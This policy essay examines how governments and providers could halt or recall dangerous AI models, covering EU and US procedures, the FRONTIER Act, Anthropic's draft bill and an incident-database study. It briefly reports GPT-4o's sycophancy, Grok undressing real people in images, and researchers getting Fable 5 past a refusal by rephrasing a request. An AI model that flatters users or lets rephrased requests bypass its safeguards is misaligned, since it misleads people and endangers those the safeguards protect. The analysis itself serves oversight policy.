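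Stopping an agent doesn't reverse what it has already done. Perez's examples are an agent that sells off an investment portfolio and one that erases a computer's files. Stopping halfway through a task can also cause harm. Perez compares some AI systems to process plants, which operators have to shut down in sequence. If the insurer's agent were moving customers to new policies, a sudden halt might leave some with their old policy cancelled and no new one in place. The AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to halt "in a safe state", but Perez points out that it doesn't define one. For the insurer, a safe halt might mean letting the agent finish the policy it was working on, then handing the rest to staff.

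## Is an order faster than a provider acting on its own?

An order is rarely faster than a provider that accepts there is a problem. Such a provider can take a model off its own servers within a day or two, without first holding a hearing or finding a legal basis. An order saves time when the provider disputes the danger or would rather wait, but only if the authority learns of the flaw early enough.

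### Where does the time go?

Getting a flawed model out of use takes up to five stages.

| Stage | What happens | Can a legal power shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone able to act learns of the flaw | Not the power to order a recall, but reporting duties and official testing can |
| Decision | The provider or an authority concludes that the model should go | Yes, if the provider is unwilling |
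| Order | The authority hears the provider and issues the order | No, because only the legal route has this stage |
| Execution | Whoever holds the copies switches them off | Slightly, through deadlines and penalties |
| Confirmation | Someone checks that the copies have stopped | Rarely, but the law can require proof |

A recall power mainly helps by letting someone other than the provider decide that a model is too dangerous to keep running. With this power, the European Commission can make that decision about Heron, a model run by the imaginary company Alder, instead of leaving it to Alder alone. The Commission then has to go through the order stage, which takes at least ten working days unless the case is urgent.

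The law can also make an order unnecessary by imposing a duty in advance. Perez describes the US TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, under which people can ask an online platform to remove intimate images of them published without their consent. The platform must do so within 48 hours of a valid request, without a court order. A similar law for models could require Alder to disable Heron within 48 hours of a defined event, such as a second successful attack on a hospital. This would work only if the event were easy to recognise. A platform can usually tell what a photograph shows, but Alder could argue for weeks about whether Heron had made an attack possible.

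Officials often have to rely on the company to confirm that it has complied. The US Federal Trade Commission gave Everalbum 90 days and Rite Aid 45 days to carry out its deletion orders. Each company then had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement, because outsiders can't easily check that no copy remains. A recall of a hosted model is easier to check. Officials could send Heron a request and see whether it responded, although that wouldn't show whether Alder was still using the model internally.

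### How fast can a willing provider move?

The best-documented rollback by a provider is OpenAI's reversal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025. The update had made the model sycophantic, so it flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It monitored use of the model over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

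The episode lasted about five days, and detection took more than half of that. Once OpenAI recognised the problem, it took hours to apply a partial fix and about two days to complete the rollback.

OpenAI could have caught the sycophancy sooner. Before the release, some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so the company released it. A recall power would hardly have helped at that point, since an authority would have had even less evidence than OpenAI did.

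This rollback was easy because OpenAI agreed that the update was a mistake, had a better version ready, and could choose which version ChatGPT's users received. A rollback would be harder for Alder if the flaw were Heron's skill at breaking into networks, because Heron 2.0 might have the same skill and security firms might be paying for it.

Providers don't seem to have published a similarly detailed account of any rollback in 2026. Other evidence suggests that companies can withdraw a model quickly when they control the copies. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016, after it began posting racist messages. For business customers with reserved computing capacity, Microsoft says it can now move traffic from one model to another in 20 to 30 minutes without interrupting the service. Anthropic's two models became unavailable within hours of the US government's letter in June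 2026, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy about a day after the data-protection authority's order in 2023.

### How much notice do companies give before retiring a model?

Scheduled retirement is much slower, because its purpose is to give customers time to prepare. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets a minimum notice period of three months for specialised variants, such as those for coding, compared with the company's usual six. On 11 June 2026, the company gave six months' notice that it would shut down the original version of GPT-5 on 11 December.

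Anthropic used to promise at least six months' notice as well, but now promises 60 days. It gave users of Claude Opus 3 about 27 weeks in 2025 and users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 less than nine weeks in 2026.

Google announces a withdrawal date for each model but doesn't state a general minimum notice period. According to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, Google gave three months' notice in July 2026 that it would stop hosting a group of open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Anyone with a downloaded copy of gpt-oss-20b can still run it.

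AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* sets a minimum of six months for models that reached Amazon's Bedrock service before 7 September 2026. The table gives the newer rule.

| Company | Usual notice | Shorter notice | Limits before the final date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months | 3 months for specialised variants, sometimes 2 weeks for previews | None stated |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | None stated | None stated |
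| Google | Varies by model | None stated | No new access in the last month |
| Microsoft | Date set at launch, usually 18 months ahead, with a reminder at least 60 days before | 30 days for previews | No new customers after 12 months |
| AWS (Bedrock) | 6 months for most models | 45 days for some | No new customers once notice begins |

These schedules would be too slow for a dangerous model, and both OpenAI and Microsoft reserve the right to move faster. Microsoft can order an "emergency retirement" if it finds a security or compliance problem. A provider that had promised six months' notice without such an exception might hesitate to remove a model quickly, for fear that customers would sue.

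Providers also do not always set a retirement date or keep to it. In September 2026, less than three weeks before an image model was due to be retired, Google postponed the retirement by more than five months. Anthropic deprecated Claude Mythos Preview on 9 June 2026 but as of December had not set a retirement date.

Some customers may keep access to a retired model even after the final date. OpenAI sometimes lets developers continue using one by paying for dedicated capacity, and AWS allows private arrangements between a customer and the model's provider. If Alder retired Heron early because it was dangerous, an authority would need to ask whether any customer had made such an arrangement.

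### Grok: a provider that acted in part

In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok, the AI chatbot on the social network X, to undress real people, including children, in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of sexual images of children at at least 23,000.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and gave it until 9 January to explain how it would protect UK users. X met the deadline, according to The National (2026). The law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* says the reply did not satisfy Ofcom, which opened a formal investigation on 12 January. That day Prime Minister Keir Starmer warned, "If X cannot control Grok, we will", according to The Star's *UK regulator opens probe into X over sexualised AI imagery* (2026).

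A nationwide restriction on Grok took effect in Malaysia on 12 January, according to Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images* (2026). Malaysia acted without waiting for an investigation in Britain or for X to change the chatbot.

By 15 January, X had told Ofcom it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026) welcomed the change but continued its investigation. The change was narrower than a complete ban, since X said Grok would stop undressing real people in places where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026).

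X changed Grok within ten days of Ofcom's first contact and within three days of the start of the formal investigation. Ofcom had not ordered the change. The investigation, Malaysia's restriction and public anger probably all contributed, but the dates alone can't show which mattered most. Malaysia's restriction took effect sooner than X's change but covered only one country.

After the partial fix, regulators had to find out what Grok still allowed. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-generated images still on the platform. Some may have predated the fix, so the report is stronger evidence of poor removal of old images than of a failed filter.

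The official investigations have moved far more slowly than X. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its case in October, nine months after opening it. The European Commission has also investigated X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or enforcement of those it already has. The EU's new ban on AI tools that make such images took effect on 2 December, more than ten months after X changed Grok.

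Heron's case could be harder than Grok's. X could stop Grok from making one kind of image and leave the rest of the chatbot running, and almost nobody defended the images in public. If Alder restricted Heron's hacking abilities only in countries that complained, criminals could use the model from elsewhere to attack the same hospitals.

### Five routes from the same starting point

Suppose that Alder's engineers discover on a Monday, day 0, that Heron will help almost anyone break into hospital networks. Alder runs every copy on its own servers. There are five ways in which Heron might go offline:

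- **Willing provider:** Alder takes a day to decide and a day to disable Heron, roughly as long as OpenAI's rollback took.
- **Ordinary deprecation:** Alder announces Heron's retirement on day 0 and gives between 60 days and six months' notice.
- **Urgent EU request:** the Commission needs three days to check the evidence and approve a recall. It skips the prior hearing, and Alder complies within a day.
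- **Ordinary EU request:** the Commission spends eight weeks questioning Alder and testing Heron. The hearing adds 15 days, and Alder complies within a day.
- **US emergency directive:** the government uses the method of June 2026, when Anthropic's models went offline about a day after Amazon had warned officials.

In the simplest case, Alder accepts that the flaw is serious and tells the authorities about it on day 0. If Alder disputes the flaw, it does nothing voluntarily but obeys any order while challenging that order. The dispute also leads Commission officials to want more evidence, which adds two weeks in the urgent case and four in the ordinary one. In the late-notice case, the authorities learn of the flaw on day 30.

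Of these figures, only the length of the EU hearing comes from the law. The US figure comes from a single case, and the time Commission officials would need is a guess, because they have never publicly used the power.

| Route | Alder agrees, authority learns on day 0 | Alder disputes the flaw | Authority learns on day 30 | Both problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing provider | Day 2 | No early removal | Day 2 | No early removal |
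| Ordinary deprecation | Day 60 to about day 183 | At Heron's normal retirement, perhaps a year or more away | Day 60 to about day 183 | At Heron's normal retirement |
| Urgent EU request | Day 4 | Day 18 | Day 34 | Day 48 |
| Ordinary EU request | Day 72 | Day 100 | Day 102 | Day 130 |
| US emergency directive | Day 1 | Day 1 | Day 31 | Day 31 |

If Alder agrees to withdraw Heron and everyone learns of the problem at the same time, an order saves almost no time. The US directive is faster by a day, which is well within the uncertainty of the estimates. The ordinary EU request is so slow that Alder could retire Heron on a 60-day commercial schedule before the Commission could force Alder to act.

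The ranking changes if Alder disputes the flaw, because even the ordinary request is then much faster than waiting for Alder to retire the model for its own reasons. Anthropic, for example, doesn't plan to retire Claude Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027.

Late discovery delays every order by 30 days but does not delay a willing provider. Late discovery and an unwilling provider are likely to occur together, because a provider that thinks a flaw is minor has little reason to report it. The EU's reporting deadlines may not help, since they apply to serious incidents, and a flaw that nobody has yet exploited may not count as one.

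The comparison between an order and voluntary action comes down to a simple rule. Let *r* be the number of days by which the authority learns of the flaw later than the provider, and *a* the number of days it then needs to issue an order. If execution takes equally long either way, the order is faster only when the provider would take longer than this to decide for itself:

*r* + *a*

With *a* = 3, an urgent EU request would be faster than Alder acting on its own if the Commission learned of the flaw on day 0 and Alder hesitated for more than three days. If the Commission learned of it on day 30, Alder would have to hesitate for more than 33 days. Learning of the flaw a week earlier would bring every order forward by a week, whereas faster execution could save at most a day.

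The table leaves out two possibilities. Alder might refuse to obey, in which case the EU dates would mean little, because the Commission can't switch Heron off itself. Alder might also act early because it expected an order, as many manufacturers do when they recall products. The Commission would then have sped up the decision without issuing an order.

### How often is legal authority what's missing?

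Perez's study of AI incidents gives some idea of how often a new legal power might help, although he didn't measure how long each stop took. His cases came from the AI Incident Database, which is maintained by a nonprofit and includes near harms as well as harms. Its May 2026 snapshot had 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. Perez used 80 to develop his method and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the rest.

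The models first classified the incidents by whether AI was central to the harm, which removed 187 and left 1,213. For the rest, they recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Perez resolved differences between the models' answers using rules he had fixed in advance.

Perez recorded no stop in 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or 80%. Those incidents include some where the company acted too late, as well as those where it never acted, because he didn't count a withdrawal that came after the harm was complete. For example, after a security robot hit a small child in a Californian shopping mall in 2016, the mall took its robots off patrol within days, but he classified the case as having no stop.

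Companies and public authorities stopped systems about equally often. Of the 241 stops, 76 were private decisions, such as a developer withdrawing its own product, and 34 were cut-offs by platforms or cloud companies. Agencies ordered 58 and courts 41. In the other 32, a technical mechanism stopped the system automatically. The database probably understates voluntary action, since a company that quietly fixes a flaw before anyone gets hurt is unlikely to appear in it.

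Perez then divided the 972 cases in which no one stopped the system. In 340, someone could have stopped it but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but he concluded that the necessary legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 and the necessary technology in 126.

On those figures, new legal powers might have helped in about half of all the unstopped cases:

506 ÷ 972 = 52%

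That is closer to an upper limit than a prediction, because an authority with the right power would still have had to learn of each case in time and decide to act.

The figure of 506 also depends heavily on one coding choice. Perez classified deepfakes and other harmful AI-generated content on platforms as legal gaps because he judged that the main things missing were a legal duty and a remedy that works across borders. He acknowledges that nobody can reliably screen out such content in advance, so another researcher might classify many of these cases as technical. Perez put 236 of the 506 legal gaps under informational harm, the category that includes much of this content. If all 236 counted as technical, the legal share would fall from 80% to 43%. That overstates the likely change, since not every informational harm is a deepfake, but it shows that reclassifying these cases could remove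 the legal majority.

The classifications were also uncertain. The two models agreed in about 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed five of the classifications. He has no measure of agreement on whether a gap was legal or technical.

It can be especially hard to tell whether someone failed to use an available stop or nobody had the authority to order one. Suppose Alder could have disabled Heron but chose not to, and no official had the power to make it do so. One reader might say that Alder ignored an available stop, and another that the law lacked a power to compel one.

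The result reverses for agentic systems, which act largely on their own. Of the 35 agentic cases in which something necessary was missing, five lacked authority and 30 lacked technology. The pattern was similar for physical harm, where only 20% of cases lacked authority. Perez didn't plan this comparison in advance, and he considers the degree of autonomy the least reliable of his descriptive classifications.

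An authority considering a recall might see some of the technical gaps differently. In 18 of the physical-harm cases, the system was a chatbot or something similar, and most of the harm was self-harm or resulted from medical advice. The provider could presumably have switched off the whole chatbot, but it seems to have lacked a way to recognise a dangerous conversation and end it in time.

The agentic result comes mostly from vehicles and robots, which were involved in 15 and eight of the 30 technical gaps, respectively. Only six gaps involved software agents, which is too few to predict whether an authority facing a runaway agent built on Heron would lack the power or the means to stop it.

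## What evidence and review should an order require?

An authority should be able to stop a model for a few days on incomplete evidence, but keeping it offline should require stronger evidence and independent approval. Neither of two rival US proposals quite does this. The FRONTIER Act would let an official act immediately but could keep judges from reviewing the evidence for 45 days. A draft bill from Anthropic would require the government to persuade a judge before acting.

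### How sure should an authority be?

Perez uses an escalator's stop button to illustrate the risks of both failing to order a withdrawal and ordering one needlessly. In February 2026, a man was caught in the steps of an escalator at a Massachusetts station for more than twenty minutes while riders passed him without pressing the button, and he later died. But a needless stop can also injure riders.

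Suppose a researcher shows the government that Heron, the model made by the imaginary company Alder, can plan an attack on hospital networks. Alder calls the demonstration a fluke, and it would take three weeks to find out who is right.

The argument for stopping Heron now is that criminals may not wait three weeks. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that some mistakes with the most advanced models can't be undone, so a model should be taken down before the case is argued. Alder is also a poor judge of the danger, because it loses money every day Heron is offline, while hospitals and patients would suffer most from an attack.

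A simple calculation shows how much the answer depends on the possible harm. Let *p* be the chance that Heron would cause a disaster during those three weeks, *H* the cost of the disaster and *C* the cost of the halt. Stopping Heron is worthwhile if:

*p* × *H* > *C*

If the halt costs Alder and its customers $30 million a day, *C* is $630 million. Officials should then stop Heron if *p* is above 6.3% for a $10 billion disaster, or above 63% for a $1 billion disaster. A rule that required danger to be more likely than not would be much too strict for the worst cases. In practice, officials would have to guess all three numbers.

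People who want a higher threshold can point to the US export-control order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026. Katie Moussouris, a security executive, read the Amazon research behind the order and thought it should never have led to export controls. In her account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the researchers gave the models code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but agreed to "fix this code", and the researchers then manually took several steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the fixes.

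Other cybersecurity experts told the administration that competing models had the same weakness, according to Axios. A US official said the government had also run its own tests, but Perez notes that the government disclosed no specific national-security finding.

If the order was a mistake, it did considerable harm. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said the order left defenders less time to prepare before attackers could make full use of such models. The security expert Alex Stamos said companies were signing backup contracts with suppliers outside the United States. They may keep those suppliers long after the models have returned.

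Officials might also use withdrawal or recall orders to punish a company they dislike. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, Anthropic won a preliminary ruling on 26 March 2026 against the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that Judge Rita Lin rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand a US company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it. Her ruling was not final and concerned a different power, but it gives reason to take the risk seriously.

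Mowshowitz considers the June order baseless but still thinks the White House needs to be able to take a model offline in an emergency. He wants a formal procedure that a company can quickly challenge in court. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, wants courts to apply "a meaningful standard", but says the standard can't be so high that the government never uses the power when it needs to.

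People disagree about what a harmless demonstration proves. Defenders of the June order could say that the bypass showed the safeguards had failed, even if the researchers did nothing dangerous with it. Mowshowitz proposes testing the bypass on real software with a flaw that Mythos 5 can exploit and older models can't, to see whether it makes Fable 5 more useful to an attacker than those older models.

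Whether criminals can get the same help elsewhere is a good test for a recall, because removing Heron achieves little if they can. But it can't be the only test, because if five companies sold equally dangerous models, each could argue against a recall by pointing to the other four.

### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

Six House members, three from each party, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. BillTrack50's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, referred to two House committees. The advocacy group ARI, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), preferred it to an earlier proposal but said it still needed critical changes.

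Under section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, supply or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". If the Secretary used this power against Heron, the timetable would be:

- **Day 0:** a provisional order takes effect when Alder receives it. The Secretary needs only a preliminary determination of the risk, but must first let Alder respond and fix the problem unless there is no time.
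- **By day 10:** Alder can apply for a hearing.
- **Within 30 days of the application:** the Secretary holds the hearing and decides. The Secretary must give Alder all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it.
- **By day 45:** the provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has issued a final one, which lasts 90 days and is renewable on a new finding.

Alder could ask a federal court in Washington to review the evidence only after a final order. Before that, it could bring only constitutional claims. The department that stopped Heron would therefore also run the first hearing. Anthropic's public model was offline for 19 days in June, and it could have been back online before a judge was allowed to review the evidence.

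The bill requires a final order to include a technical assessment if the department has published methods for making one. This gives a Secretary who wants to avoid that work an odd incentive not to publish any methods.

Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would require the Commerce Department to petition a federal court and show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

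A draft bill would let a court suspend an AI model for an initial 45 days, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026). The bill covers models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The draft was unfinished, with an empty findings section and some penalties left blank. It doesn't name Anthropic, but Cimino confirmed that the company had shared it with a few congressional offices.

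Safety advocates preferred the FRONTIER Act, but the two texts set almost the same threshold of danger. The FRONTIER Act also requires an imminent risk and uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. It counts only harm from a single incident, so the Secretary might have no power to act if criminals used Heron against a hundred hospitals in separate attacks that killed one person each.

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft differ mainly in who decides and what happens if the evidence is evenly balanced. In that case, the Secretary could take Heron offline under the FRONTIER Act, whereas under Anthropic's draft Heron would stay online until a judge was persuaded. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The judge would also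 have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model online.

Calvin's objection seems right, and Congress could meet it by adding a sentence. The problem with evidence would be harder to fix. The draft relies on outside evaluators, who must report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. But it sets no standards for evaluators and lets the developer pay them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding checks. If Alder chose a lenient evaluator, the department might have little evidence to show a judge. The FRONTIER Act would license evaluators and require them to be independent of the industry.

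Anthropic had earlier proposed a lower threshold. On 10 June, it published a framework that would let governments block models posing a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Besides weapons, attacks and escapes, the framework covered AI that speeds up AI development (Quartz, 2026). Two days later, the government took Anthropic's models offline. The company objected that such a power should be part of a "transparent, fair, clear" statutory process. Hashim reads the later draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself from a capricious government. That may well explain the change, but being subject to an improvised order doesn't make Anthropic wrong about the need for a judge.

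Both texts try to prevent another improvised order. The FRONTIER Act would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might get around this by citing another legal basis, such as the military-intelligence rule that Commerce cited in June. Stanciuc says Anthropic's draft bars other agencies from suspending a model, but Cimino says it would not replace export controls. Unless the final wording settles that point, the draft might not protect Anthropic from the kind of order it received.

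### What the 2010 drilling ban shows

In *Hornbeck v. Salazar*, a US court considered whether the government could halt a whole industry's work as a precaution. On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and started a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. On 28 May, with the well still leaking, the Interior Department imposed a six-month ban on new deepwater drilling, which stopped work on 33 wells. Nobody yet knew exactly why the rig had failed, so the department feared that others might fail too.

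Hornbeck Offshore Services, whose ships supplied the rigs, sued. On 22 June, Judge Martin Feldman suspended the ban because he thought it was probably "arbitrary and capricious". Under this test, a judge asks whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and rationally explained its decision, and doesn't substitute his own view for the agency's.

Feldman was not satisfied with the department's explanation, which did not show why one rig's failure meant that every rig drilling in more than 500 feet of water was an imminent danger. The department's report also gave the impression that outside engineers had endorsed the ban, but several of them publicly denied doing so.

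Under the FRONTIER Act, judges would apply the same test to final orders. They would probably uphold an order that was based on careful tests of Heron and limited to Heron, but an order against every model of Heron's size would need evidence that the others shared the flaw. The June order might have been hard to defend under this test, because it covered Mythos 5 as well as the public Fable 5. Mowshowitz argues that even a real danger from Fable 5 would not have justified taking Mythos 5 away from the few organisations that had it.

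Hornbeck won in court within four weeks of the ban, but drilling didn't resume. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar said he would issue a new ban, and did so on 12 July with a fuller explanation. He lifted it on 12 October, but the department didn't approve a deepwater well of the kind it had halted until the end of February 2011. A company that wins in court may still have to wait for the regulator to cooperate. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by barring a second provisional order over the same conduct unless the facts were materially different.

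A government study that September estimated that the six-month halt could temporarily eliminate 8,000 to 12,000 jobs on the Gulf Coast. The benefit is unknown, because nobody can tell whether another rig would have exploded without the halt. If no attack followed a recall of Heron, it would be just as unclear whether the recall had prevented one. Officials would say it had, and Alder would dispute that there had ever been a danger.

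### Who should decide first?

The two US proposals and the EU's ordinary procedure for a recall represent three ways to divide the decision.

| Design | Example | When could Heron go offline? | When does a judge examine the evidence? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agency acts first | FRONTIER Act, in an emergency | Day 0 | After a final order, which may take 45 days | A mistaken or political order does its damage before review |
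| Only a court can act | Anthropic's draft | When the judge agrees | Before the order | Heron stays online while the agency prepares its case |
| The agency holds a hearing first | Ordinary EU request | Day 15 at the earliest | After the order, if Alder sues | Too slow for an emergency, and the agency judges its own case |

A court can act quickly. Cimino compares the draft to the way US law handles urgent dangers at work, and Mowshowitz points out that officials can get a temporary order in such cases without first notifying the employer. If a judge could issue a similar order for Heron based on a short statement of the evidence, the first two designs might differ in timing by only a day. But Heron would stay online longer if the law required a more detailed case at the start.

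A better design would combine them by letting the agency stop Heron immediately, but only for about a week, after which it would need a judge's permission to continue. The judge could accept a reasonable suspicion at that stage and require test results after a month. Under such a rule, Commerce would have had to show a judge its evidence against Fable 5 by about 19 June. A judge who knows little about AI might let a dangerous model return, so the court would need its own technical advisers.

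A hearing before the order suits problems that can wait, such as missing safety documents. Even in an emergency, there may be time for a one-day hearing.

### What happens after a model stops?

None of the forty instruments Perez surveyed fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what the company must preserve and when the model may return.

The FRONTIER Act handles restarting a model better than most recall powers do. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it and describe any fix that would remove the danger. The Secretary would have to lift the order once Alder met the conditions, and would have 14 days to answer an application to lift it. Boeing's 737 MAX returned to service under published conditions, but Anthropic's models did not. People involved told Axios afterwards that the government still needed a clear process with timelines.

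The conditions must be ones a company can meet. Alder could show that independent testers had failed to get a working attack plan in 10,000 attempts, but it could not show that no request would ever produce one.

If Alder repaired Heron overnight and deleted the faulty version, nobody could later check whether the order had been justified. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the weights and operating records after an order, but section 8 of the FRONTIER Act has no such requirement. A preserved model could be stolen, and the records may contain private conversations, so the law would need to limit who could see them and for how long.

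The FRONTIER Act would entitle Alder to everything the Secretary relied on, with no exception for classified intelligence. That protects Alder from an accusation it can't answer, but an official might hesitate to act if disclosing the evidence would expose a spy. An independent judge could review such material privately and give Alder a summary.

**Critical users.** A FRONTIER Act order could apply only to certain people, uses or means of access. The Secretary could therefore let hospitals keep Heron while cutting off the public, though the section does not require the Secretary to consider this. A hospital with verified staff can probably keep Heron safely if the danger is misuse by strangers. But if Heron itself is sabotaging its users' work, hospitals should be among the first to lose it, and they need another way to do the job.

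The FRONTIER Act's section on emergency orders doesn't provide for compensation. US constitutional law offers companies little help when a halt is temporary. In 2002, for example, the Supreme Court held that a 32-month building ban around Lake Tahoe did not automatically require payment to landowners. In the EU, a company can sue the Commission for damages, but it has to prove a sufficiently serious breach of the law.

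It would make more sense to compensate companies when officials ignored or misrepresented the evidence than to pay for every order that turned out to be unnecessary. Officials often have to act before they know whether an order is needed, and paying for every unnecessary one would make them too cautious. Customers deserve compensation more than Alder does, since the insurer that built its claims software on Heron did nothing to cause the danger. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion, BP paid $100 million into a fund for rig workers who lost their jobs because of the drilling ban. AI providers could pay into a similar fund in advance, which would help critical users without making a regulator weigh the cost to its own budget.

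### What does Perez propose?

Perez wants laws to ensure that someone can stop a dangerous system and to prepare for times when the stop fails. The first part includes the duties and infrastructure powers he proposes for AI agents, as well as an enforceable right for authorities and independent evaluators to see the evidence that a stop must be based on.

That right would address the weakness that Mowshowitz and Bullock see in Anthropic's draft, where officials may depend on an evaluator the company chose. With direct access to Heron's test results and records of attempted attacks, the Commerce Department could build a case in days. But each additional organisation that can examine a model is another target for thieves. Access would also do little good if the authority had nobody able to interpret the evidence.

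The second part follows from Perez's view that failure is normal in complex systems. He calls for redundancy and for fallbacks that don't depend on AI. For the insurer, that could mean keeping enough trained staff to process urgent claims by hand. A second AI model might be cheaper, but it could share Heron's flaw or become unavailable under the same order.

Companies will object to paying for staff and procedures they may never use, and small ones may be unable to afford them. A law could limit the duty to services such as hospitals, power grids and payments, where an interruption can be dangerous. Fallbacks would also make it easier to justify an order on incomplete evidence. If they cut the cost of the three-week halt in the calculation above from $630 million to $210 million, officials could justify stopping Heron when the probability of a $10 billion disaster was 2.1%, rather than 6.3%.
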